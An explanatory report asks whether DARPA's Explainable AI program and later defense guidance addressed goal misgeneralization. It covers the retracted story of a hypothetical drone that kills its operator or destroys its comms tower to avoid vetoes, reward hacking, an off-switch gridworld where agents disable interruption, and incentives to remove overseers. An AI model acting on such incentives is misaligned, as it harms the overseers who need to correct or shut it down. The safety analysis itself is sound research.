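# Did defense explainable-AI programs address goal misgeneralization?

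## The rogue-drone story and what goal misgeneralization means

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. It matters to armed forces because they want machines that act partly on their own but that a person can still stop. From May 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program, which paid research teams to make machine-learning systems explainable to military users. Defense departments have since called for systems people can understand and govern in their guidance on "responsible AI". Judging whether any of this work addressed goal misgeneralization requires distinguishing it from a closely related failure, which is the one described in the much-repeated story of an Air Force drone that killed its operator.

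### The Hamilton story

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the rogue-drone story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. It was a thought experiment, although he presented it as a simulated test.

In Hamilton's account, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* (2023), an AI-enabled drone must find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. The drone scores points for each site it destroys. When the operator vetoes a strike, the drone misses out on points, so it kills the operator. The trainers then add a penalty for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders, so the operator can no longer veto strikes.

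On 2 June the Society amended its write-up of the conference. Hamilton had told it that he "mis-spoke" in the talk: the scenario was hypothetical, it came from outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested weaponized AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim False. Hamilton still maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see "that this is a plausible outcome."

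The story also has holes. The War Zone questioned how a drone that needed human approval for lethal strikes could have fired on its operator, and why anyone would deduct points for hitting friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright, for instance by geofencing. The story is therefore not evidence of anything a drone has done, but it is still a useful hard case. AI safety researchers would call both the operator and the tower overseers, meaning people or channels that can veto, correct or switch off the agent. An agent that gains by removing its overseer is about the worst thing an explanation could fail to reveal.

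### How an agent can learn the wrong goal from the right points

Hamilton's drone learns from points, which makes it an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers write a reward function, the rule that gives out the points. Training then produces a policy, a mapping from the situations the agent observes to the actions it takes. The designers don't write the policy themselves. Rewards shape it during training, and once training stops the policy runs without them. The range of situations the agent met in training is its training distribution, and anything outside that range is off-distribution.

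*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration that this gap matters. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

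The reward function correctly rewarded the agent only for getting coins. But as long as the coin was at the far right, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere.

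"Go right" is only a hypothesis about the agent's goal, and "go to the end wall" would explain its behavior in an ordinary level just as well. So Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This is an intervention test, which deliberately changes the environment to check a claim about why an agent acts as it does. The coin still had some influence, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

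When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains in theory when training leaves room for goal misgeneralization. Ordinary training aims to maximize the average score, and levels that distinguish the two goals may be too rare to affect the average much. An alternative objective, minimax expected regret, tries to shrink the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score where that gap is largest. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately achieves the average-score objective, but not when it approximately achieves the regret objective. In its grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory predicts.

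Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot smoothly around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. The agent's competence made the outcome worse, which is the main reason to treat goal misgeneralization as its own category.

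Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows in the new environment. p_agt(τ) averages over agents that each pursue some possible goal, and p_dev(τ) averages over "devices", fixed rules that aim at nothing in particular. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In a maze small enough to compute these values, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model, where lower means more likely. An agent that got lost scored 72 and 69, so the device model fits it slightly better. The method doesn't scale, because it needs a list of possible goals with sensible weights and the computation soon becomes intractable.

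Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning: the agent remains capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior there fits some other goal. Both definitions use "goal" to describe behavior, and neither requires the network to represent a goal internally. They leave open whether the network also contains such a representation for an explanation to find.

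### Why the drone story is specification gaming

A related problem is specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. In specification gaming, an agent earns high reward in an unintended way because the reward function was wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the scoring rule is flawed and cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment contains a bug or loophole, and describes the line between them as fuzzy.

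Langosco and colleagues offer a practical test that uses the agent's score to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. An agent that games its specification scores well on the reward function as written, whereas one with a misgeneralized goal scores badly, like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and earns no reward.

Hamilton's drone scores more points than an obedient drone would. The original rule awards points for destroying missile sites and has no penalty for killing the operator, so the drone gains by killing the operator. The trainers then penalize killing the operator but not destroying the tower, so the drone destroys the tower. Both times the drone does what the scoring rule rewards, during training and with no change of circumstances. As told, then, the story describes two cases of specification gaming, and the obvious remedy is a better reward function.

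Reporting on the story tended to conflate the two problems. Stratton and Kehrt's article for The War Horse, a military news site, opens with Hamilton's drone and later quotes Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who warns that an AI system in a context it wasn't trained for "might do completely unintended things." His warning covers goal misgeneralization, as well as loss of skill, but the drone in the story doesn't fail because of an unfamiliar context.

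In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an agent failed because of its reward function or because of how it generalized. A designer may write a reward function that only approximates the real aim but happens to work across the whole training distribution, and a later failure could then be blamed on either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless distinguishes "goal misspecification" from "goal misgeneralisation" and uses the coin experiment to illustrate the latter. It also lists resisting shutdown among the things a misaligned system might do, however the misalignment arose.

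### Three routes to removing an overseer

An agent has an overseer-removal incentive when it would do better on its learned goal if its overseer could no longer intervene. Hamilton's story shows one of at least three ways this incentive can arise.

**A wrong reward function.** *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the problem that real agents could train on. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the end of a narrow corridor and loses one point per step. One tile in the corridor represents human interruption. Half the time, it holds the agent there, still losing points, until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. Walking straight through has an equal chance of scoring about 40 or −100, for an average of about −30. Pressing the button takes a few extra steps but guarantees a score near 40, and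 the reward function includes no penalty for disabling the interruption.

The researchers wanted an agent that was indifferent to interruption, and they measured this with a second score that the agent never saw. They tried two learning algorithms, both of which had an incentive to press the button. A2C learned to press it. Rainbow didn't, but its indifference depended on a small change in how the code recorded interrupted moves.

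A good score on this test can mislead too. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and tested language models on them. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on the hidden safety score in the off-switch level, roughly the maximum. It left its off-switch alone because it had not recognized that it had one. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded from the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up."

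The drone in Hamilton's story could have learned the wrong goal even if its trainers had got the reward function right, with points for approved targets only and heavy penalties for harming the operator or the communications link. Suppose that in training a veto always locked the weapon and the link was always out of range. An agent that aims at approved sites and an agent that aims at any site it can destroy would then earn the same score, because approved sites would be the only ones either could destroy. If the second agent were deployed with the link in range, it could destroy the link to stop the operator's vetoes. The reward function penalized hitting the link, but the agent could never have incurred that penalty in training.

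CoinRun and related experiments show only one part of the rogue-drone story, an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. None of those agents had an overseer to remove, and Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that highly advanced systems might prevent their own shutdown.

Some evidence also bears on whether further training would remove such a goal, as Hamilton's trainers hoped their penalty would. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in mazes, 96 of them in two stages between which the target could change. They then offered the agents pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Using a single score for each object per agent, the researchers could predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about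 90% of held-out pairs. Agents also kept favoring features of their first target after the second stage, even when those features were no longer related to reward. These are toy mazes, and the second stage rewarded something new without punishing the old preference, so the result doesn't show that a direct penalty would fail. It does count against assuming that the latest training overwrites earlier training.

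**Removing the overseer helps with almost any goal.** This can happen even if the reward function is correct and the agent generalizes correctly, because an agent with nearly any objective will achieve more of it if nobody can interrupt. The idea goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) formalizes it. In simplified form, if the overseer will step in with probability q, and stepping in reduces what the agent achieves by an expected amount L, then the veto reduces the agent's expected achievement by q × L. The agent therefore benefits from anything that lowers q, whether its goal is to destroy missile sites or collect coins.

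An agent has reason to remove its overseer only in some circumstances. It must treat its goal as settled and see no value in the overseer catching its errors. An agent that is unsure what it should do has reason to keep a better-informed human around, and under suitable conditions it will prefer to defer. The goal also can't depend on the overseer's survival and welfare, because killing the overseer would then defeat it, although the agent may still have less drastic ways to manage the veto. Finally, the agent must gain more from removing the overseer than it loses. Otherwise, it may comply, make itself indispensable, or influence the person who holds the veto.

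The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that the general thesis is weaker than its reputation suggests. He says randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent toward certain choices, with no better than even odds that it would favor its own survival. Clark replies that the sign of q × L doesn't depend on how the goals are chosen, but grants that knowing the sign without the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction." The argument therefore seems to justify checking for the incentive, but it provides little basis for estimating how often agents will act on it.

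Each route has to be detected differently. Someone reading the reward function carefully might catch the missing penalty in Hamilton's story. If the agent's goal generalized wrongly, the reward function looks fine, so an investigator has to examine the policy. If removing the operator is only a useful step toward the agent's goal, even a true statement of that goal could sound harmless, because "destroy missile sites" is what the designers asked for. An investigator would find the problem only by asking what the agent would gain if the operator went silent.

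### Post-hoc explanations

Someone with such a question about a trained agent might use a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and accounts for a model's decisions without changing how the model works. The main kinds give readers different information.

- A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a heat map of the parts of an input that most affect the model's output; Langosco and colleagues made some for their CoinRun agent.
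- A counterfactual explanation describes a minimally changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently, such as the same missile site with a school next to it.
- Reward decomposition splits the agent's predicted future reward into named parts, to show which part favors an action. (It is a borderline member of the family, since designers usually have to keep the parts separate during training.)
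- A surrogate model is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates the agent's choices closely enough for a person to read it in the agent's place.
- A policy summary is a selection of clips or situations that gives a viewer a sense of how the agent behaves overall.
- A verbal rationale is a sentence or two of plain language that a system generates to account for what the agent did.

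## Four views of what the programs achieved

Hardly anyone has asked in print whether DARPA's explainable-AI research, or the guidance defense departments issued later, addressed goal misgeneralization. The published arguments are about related questions, such as whether explanations help soldiers and whether they describe the model accurately. These arguments support four different conclusions when applied to goal misgeneralization.

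### The programs studied users, not goals

The harshest view is that the programs missed the problem, and the best evidence for it comes from the people who ran the research. David Gunning managed DARPA's XAI program. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, he and Aha (2019) wrote that the teams were assessing how well explanations improved "user understanding, user trust, and user task performance." All three measure the user, so a team could assess them without finding out what goal the agent was pursuing.

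In CoinRun, the game with the coin at the far right, a user might watch the agent play an ordinary level and ask why it jumped. "To get past the enemy" is a true answer whether the agent is trying to reach the coin or just moving right. After a hundred such answers, the user could predict the next hundred jumps and come to trust the agent, which would count as a success in a user study, but still not know which goal it had.

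The philosophers Kästner and Crook come closest to this view in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They describe explainable-AI research as a "divide-and-conquer strategy" that doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole, and they think safety requires that understanding. They criticize the field in general, so applying their argument to DARPA and goal misgeneralization goes beyond what they wrote. Langosco and colleagues provide some support for the view, since they wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. But they were introducing the topic, so they had some interest in its being new, and they weren't surveying DARPA's output.

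The weak point of this view is that DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and it isn't appropriate to trust an agent that has the wrong goal. A team that showed users such an agent and measured whether an explanation lowered their trust in it would have been studying goal misgeneralization, even if it didn't use that term. Whether this view is right therefore depends on which agents the teams showed users.

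### The programs addressed it under other names

The most charitable view is that some teams roughly addressed goal misgeneralization. No defender of the XAI program seems to have argued this in print, so the case for it has to start from the program's call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016).

One of the call's two problem areas was autonomy. DARPA asked teams to explain reinforcement-learning policies to a test operator, who would decide how and when to use the system in future missions. DARPA wrote that operating conditions "often vary from the original design specifications" and that people would want to use these systems for unanticipated missions. In this report's terms, it was worried about agents going off-distribution. It wanted explanations to convey how a system would behave in the future and, ideally, to let the user find and correct its mistakes,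 though it warned that most machine-learning techniques of the time could not support correction.

Someone trying to detect the CoinRun agent's flaw before the coin moved would want much the same thing. Some of the program's researchers went on to study game-playing agents that did well for the wrong reasons. Shah and colleagues later used similar words to express their hope that interpretability might let developers select models that produce good outputs "for good reasons".

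But an agent can act for a wrong reason without having a wrong goal. It might pursue the right goal while relying on a misleading cue, such as a number displayed on the screen. If it flounders when the cue disappears, the failure is only a loss of skill. DARPA's call doesn't separate the two failures, since a test operator would want a warning that the system will get stuck just as much. Its wording is broad enough to include goal misgeneralization but doesn't single it out.

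### Testing and control are the safeguard

Perhaps explanation was never meant to address goal misgeneralization. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are useful mainly to the people who design and troubleshoot a weapon, and much less to those who deploy it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Soldiers need to know when such a weapon will and won't work, but they can learn this without knowing why.

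For weapons that do contain opaque AI, Wood's argument depends on the human's role. If nobody supervises the weapon during its mission, nobody is there to read an explanation. Reading one beforehand doesn't help much, because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter. A list of everything that might influence it would be too long to use, and a shortened list might omit the factor that matters. If a human can override the weapon, an explanation could help in principle, but combat leaves little time to read it. Commanders given a good explanation may also conclude that anyone can operate the system. Wood would rather have people train with a particular machine until they can predict what it will do, and compares this to working with animals in combat.

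The point about reading explanations beforehand directly challenges DARPA's test-operator scenario, but it assumes that an explanation has to list the factors behind individual decisions. A statement of the agent's goal could be far shorter. An operator told "It goes right" could have predicted most of what happens when the coin is moved. It is difficult, however, to get such a statement and to know that it's true.

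Wood relies on predictability and on a human who can halt the system, and says little about off switches themselves. A fuller version of this view, which is partly a reconstruction, also draws on defense guidance to test the system for a defined set of uses, restrict it to those uses, and make sure someone can turn it off. Its main appeal is that nobody has to know what goal the agent has learned. A circuit breaker works without anyone diagnosing the fault, and a CoinRun agent that has learned to go to the far right does no harm if it only plays levels where the coin is there.

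Goal misgeneralization poses a problem for both halves of this arrangement. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent and destroyed monsters that hit it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The researchers had changed only the length of the episode, but by destroying the monsters, the agent created conditions outside its training distribution. Short test missions would not have revealed the problem.

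The off switch is harder to rely on when the agent has an incentive to remove its overseer, as in Hamilton's story. Putting the switch in hardware the agent can't affect is good engineering and may well be enough for many weapons, but this is harder to do when the switch is a person at the other end of a radio link.

Wood concedes that explanations help engineers troubleshoot systems that show "novel unwanted behaviors," a phrase that fairly describes goal misgeneralization after someone has noticed it. So he is mostly arguing about who should read the explanations, and he leaves open whether engineers could use them to find a wrong goal.

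### Post-hoc explanation was the wrong instrument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the only one of these critics to criticize the XAI program by name. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a post-hoc explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original.

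A larger problem is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. When two features are correlated, an explanation based on either one will fit the behavior, so an investigator can pick the wrong feature, as the CoinRun agent did.

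Rudin favors models simple enough for people to follow, and rejects the usual objection that they are less accurate. DARPA's call included a chart on which the most accurate methods were the least explainable. Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and calls it an example of "blind belief in the myth" of a trade-off and, in slides hosted by the Philadelphia Fed, "phony baloney". When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

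One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments shows how a readable model could help. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the policy had been a short set of rules, someone could have read "go to the yellow thing" and seen the problem before anyone thought to test a red line.

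Rudin's objection is only partly fair to DARPA. The call proposed learning interpretable models as one of three strategies, and it cited a paper Rudin had co-written among its examples. The objection applies most directly to another strategy, "model induction", in which researchers fit a surrogate model to a black box.

It's also unclear how many kinds of problem readable models can handle. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offenses, whereas the maze agent learned from pixels. In the more recent *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models "when feasible", but say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. For those models, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

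Their findings on how people use those tools are not encouraging. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 23.5% either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. They also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% of those papers included user studies. DARPA's insistence on testing explanations with people looks better by comparison.

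Other critics of post-hoc explanation want to keep the neural network and study its internals. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, say that popular post-hoc methods show only correlations. They favor mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside a network. One of its techniques is activation patching, in which researchers copy internal signals from one run of the model into another to see what changes in the output. Because this intervenes on the computation, Sengupta and colleagues argue, it can give causal evidence of misaligned reasoning. (Moshkovitz and colleagues count these methods as post-hoc too, so the real dispute is over whether to look inside the network.)

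*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urges Congress to fund research on model internals through DARPA and other agencies. It also says agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. The memo does not mention that DARPA had already run a four-year program on explaining AI.

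Critics doubt that the mechanistic approach will work. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a description short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a very large model, and that it loses the unusual cases, where the risks often are. Those are the cases in which a misgeneralized goal becomes visible. The article recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, which still means looking inside the network, but at a coarser scale.

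Even a good interpretability method might find no evidence of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues expect interpretability to help most when a model's internal computation encodes the knowledge that its actions aren't what people intended, and there is no sign that the CoinRun agent encodes such knowledge. They also warn that using these tools to select models might produce one that can deceive the tools as well.

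### Could anyone have known in 2016?

An obvious objection to blaming the programs for any of this is that no XAI team could have put the term "goal misgeneralization" in a proposal. DARPA issued its call for proposals on 10 August 2016. Langosco and colleagues released the first version of their paper in 2021, the program's last year, and called the problem "objective robustness failure". They later adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2022.

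Much of the substance was older, however. Langosco and colleagues cite work from 2015 for their point about systems preventing their own shutdown. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published two months before DARPA's call, discussed reward hacking and the trouble systems have when conditions differ from training. Research on agents that people can safely interrupt also appeared in 2016, and the gridworld with an off-switch followed in 2017, the program's first year.

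The combination of a correct reward function, intact skills and a wrong goal was missing in 2016 and emerged while the program was running. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described how a trained model could end up with an objective of its own, and Matthew Barnett suggested demonstrating the problem with a game, which Langosco and colleagues later built. The agent earned points only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

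The objection is therefore a stronger defense of the people who wrote the call than of teams that were still designing experiments in 2019 and 2020, and it doesn't apply to guidance written since 2022.

### What would count as addressing it

A fair test has to ignore the vocabulary and look at what people did. Four criteria, in rising order of difficulty, seem reasonable:

1. They named the failure, by this or any other term.
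2. They built an agent that had it, so that they knew the right answer before asking anyone to find it.
3. They measured whether explanations expose it, by checking whether people who had the explanation identified the wrong goal more often than people who didn't.
4. They did all this for an agent that gains by removing its overseer.

Few researchers anywhere had tried the last of these by 2021, so it would be harsh to call a program a failure for missing it. It belongs on the list because a mistake there would do the most harm, and because success with coins and mazes may not carry over to it. Writing guidance does not produce an agent, so the test for a policy document is whether it requires developers to do these things.

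The four views disagree mostly about facts. Did any XAI team show users an agent with a wrong goal, or did they all study agents that were merely unreliable? When an agent did succeed for the wrong reasons, did it stay competent after the researchers changed its surroundings? Can a post-hoc explanation distinguish two goals that produce identical behavior in training, or is it also ambiguous between them, as Rudin's argument suggests? Does defense guidance require anyone to check that an agent can't gain by disabling its own off switch? And when experimenters deliberately hide a goal in a model, do investigators who can see inside the network find it more often than those who can't?

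## What DARPA asked for and what it measured

The XAI program's teams could have found wrong goals without anyone having a name for them, provided they measured the right things. DARPA described what it wanted measured in its 2016 call for proposals and in slides that David Gunning presented to prospective bidders a day later.

### The end user and the three strategies

DARPA designed the program for end users, people who rely on an AI system's output but didn't build the system. Examples included the test operator of an autonomous system and an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software recommends certain activity for investigation. On DARPA's slides, the user wants to know why the machine did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The list doesn't include what the machine is trying to achieve. A good answer to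 "Why did you do that?" might mention a goal, since people often explain actions by their purpose, but it doesn't have to.

An end user is also badly placed to spot a misgeneralized goal. In CoinRun the cause lay in the training levels, and someone who sees only the trained agent has no reason to ask where the coin was during training, whereas a developer might. DARPA later widened the audience. Matt Turek, who was managing the program by then, listed end users and regulators, as well as developers who use explanations to debug a system, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. But the measures dated from 2016 and were about the end user.

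DARPA suggested three strategies for making models explainable, and said bidders could propose others.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that it learns features people can recognize. It also covers training a second network to explain the first one's decisions in words. DARPA noted that the second network might do this without identifying what the first network's features mean, so its explanations could be fluent but have little to do with the decisions.

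The interpretable-models strategy uses something more readable from the start, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects.

Rudin's objection best fits model induction, the surrogate-model strategy. DARPA thought researchers might go further and use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of the system's reasoning. Plausibility is a poor standard when the goal is in doubt. For example, the most plausible explanation of the CoinRun agent's behavior, that it's going for the coin, is wrong.

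### The autonomy challenge

DARPA wanted the teams to work on problems in two areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, a model classifies items in a mixture of video, images and other data, and an analyst rejects the false alarms. A classifier that only labels items has little scope for pursuing a goal. The autonomy area had nearly everything needed to study goal misgeneralization.

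First, a team would use reinforcement learning to train a policy for a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, that had to carry out various missions. DARPA was considering several simulators, including one for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments. The agent would then fly missions under an operator's direction and explain its behavior in an after-action review, a military debriefing. Finally, the operator would decide which future tasks to delegate to the agent. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions that mattered to the operator and was less interested in motor control. The explanations could also cover any planning or control software used alongside the learned policy.

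The operator reviews missions the agent has already flown, but must decide whether to use it on missions it hasn't, including the unanticipated ones that DARPA expected. A misgeneralized goal causes harm when the new missions differ from the ones reviewed. In a CoinRun version of this task, the operator would review a hundred levels with the coin at the far right, then decide whether to send the agent into a level where the coin is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues later ran a very similar experiment.

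DARPA's evaluation sequence had users perform tasks with the system while it explained itself. An evaluator would then measure how well the model had learned its task and how much the explanations helped, with existing machine-learning techniques as a baseline. The sequence didn't include flying the unfamiliar mission and comparing the result with what the operator had expected. DARPA did ask for the problems to vary and become harder, so that teams couldn't over-engineer their systems for one of them, but a harder problem doesn't necessarily show which of two goals a system has learned. In CoinRun, for example, an evaluator could keep adding enemies and obstacles but would learn nothing about the agent's goal without moving the coin.

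After-action review suits the rogue-drone case less well, because the operator must still be there to conduct it. That isn't a problem in a simulator, where the log would record the agent destroying its communications link, provided the agent was able to attack the link during the exercise.

### What each measure could register

Suppose a team had put the CoinRun agent through DARPA's evaluation without knowing the agent was flawed. The evaluator would first have recorded the agent's performance, which would have been very good on ordinary levels. The evaluator would then have judged the explanations on five measures, which DARPA ranked roughly from basic to sophisticated.

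The first measure was user satisfaction, for which users would rate how clear and useful they found an explanation. These ratings wouldn't show whether the explanation had the agent's goal right. "It jumps over enemies to reach the coin" is clear and sounds useful, so it would probably score well even if the agent had a different goal. By 2019, teams were using a version that also had users rate accuracy, but a user who doesn't know the agent's real goal can only rate how accurate the explanation seems.

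DARPA's second measure was the user's mental model, meaning their own picture of how the system works, and it had five parts. One was understanding individual decisions, which wouldn't help with the CoinRun agent because a true account of a jump fits both getting the coin and going right. Another was understanding the overall model. A user who really understood the agent would know that it goes right, but the evaluator needs a reference answer to grade against, and an evaluator who mistakenly believes that the agent's goal is to get the coin would mark the user wrong.

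Assessing the agent's strengths and weaknesses could reveal that it does badly when the coin is moved, but only if someone tests it that way. Even then, the result wouldn't distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, because an agent that runs past the coin and one that gets stuck both fail the test.

The fourth part, predicting what the system will do, gave the framework its best chance of detecting a misgeneralized goal. Users who think the agent's goal is the coin will make a wrong prediction the first time they see a level with the coin in the middle. How much this lowers their score depends on how often such levels appear. Suppose the two goals lead to different behavior in a fraction *d* of the test situations. A user who has the wrong goal in mind but otherwise predicts perfectly will score 1 − *d* on average. If *d* is 2%, that user averages 98% and looks like an expert. With 20 randomly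 chosen questions, the chance that none of them separates the goals is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. An evaluator who suspected a particular wrong goal could easily choose questions that separate the goals, but one who suspected nothing would include such questions only by chance.

Traditional ways of scoring users' predictions of an AI can also produce misleading results, according to Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, most of them at Oregon State University, which had a team in the XAI program. In a study with 69 participants, they tried a newer measure, "Loss in Value", to find out which users their explanations served well. Prediction tasks are still useful because they can separate what a machine will do from what it ought to do, as a test for wrong goals must. Turek described a study in which radiologists were better at predicting an algorithm's output on a collapsed lung than at predicting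 the condition itself.

The last part of the mental model was a prediction that DARPA labeled "How do I intervene", and it is the closest the framework came to Hamilton's drone. DARPA's slides didn't explain it, but presumably the user had to say what they would do to stop or redirect the system. The answer would show whether the user knew how the controls worked, but not what the agent would do about them.

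In the off-switch gridworld built by Leike and colleagues, a user could correctly explain that the interruption tile holds the agent in place, even while the agent was on its way to press the button that disables the tile. To catch this, the evaluator would also have to ask what the agent would do if it could prevent the intervention. Intervening and watching the agent would be better still, but only if the agent could resist. For example, if the simulator always keeps the communications link out of the drone's reach, "I'd veto the strike by radio" will be the right answer in every trial.

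The third measure was task performance, meaning whether an explanation led users to make better decisions, such as which missions to delegate. An agent with a wrong goal performs well on familiar missions, so a good explanation of its skills would lead users to delegate more to it, and the score would rise. The score would fall only if the agent's goal diverged from the intended one on some of the missions. DARPA also allowed evaluators to introduce artificial decision tasks to diagnose what the user had understood. A level with the coin in the wrong place would be such a task, so the framework allowed this test but did not call for it.

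DARPA's fourth measure, trust, concerned "appropriate future use". It suits a team that already knows its agent has a wrong goal. An evaluator who doesn't know this has to judge how much trust is appropriate from the agent's record, and the CoinRun agent's record on ordinary levels is excellent. By 2019 the measure had narrowed to the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and decisions. A user can correctly trust every decision the agent makes on ordinary levels without knowing that it would ignore a coin placed behind it.

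DARPA listed correctability last and labeled it "extra credit". It covered identifying errors, correcting them and continuing to train the system. This would work quite well in CoinRun once somebody had seen the agent run past a coin, since adding a few levels with the coin in random places greatly improved its behavior. But users can correct an error only after it appears, which is too late if the agent's first visible error is to destroy the link that carries their corrections.

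In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha reprinted the original framework, but their table of categories for measuring teams' systems omits the two items most concerned with control, intervention and correctability. The table covers satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust, and adds a category for checking explanations against preset criteria. Its mental-model entry includes whether users can predict the system's behavior "in new situations", which improves on the 2016 wording. How well this could reveal goal misgeneralization would depend largely on whether a team took "new" to mean another ordinary level or a level with the coin moved.

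The experimental design was also sound. Gunning and Aha described four conditions in which users would work with the system's explanations, without them, with only part of them, or with a state-of-the-art system that gave no explanations. Comparing the first two is the obvious way to test whether explanations expose a wrong goal, but the framework didn't require an agent known to have one.

### What the program did

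DARPA expected to fund eight to twelve development teams, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and it funded eleven. Three worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone, so six teams worked on the kind of agent that can misgeneralize a goal. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and helped design the measures. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

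The original plan gave teams 18 months to work on their own problems, followed by 30 months on common problems defined by the evaluator. In November 2017 DARPA was considering two strategy games, a driving simulator and the ArduPilot simulator for the autonomy side. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems. The program eventually dropped the common problems, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), by Gunning and three colleagues.

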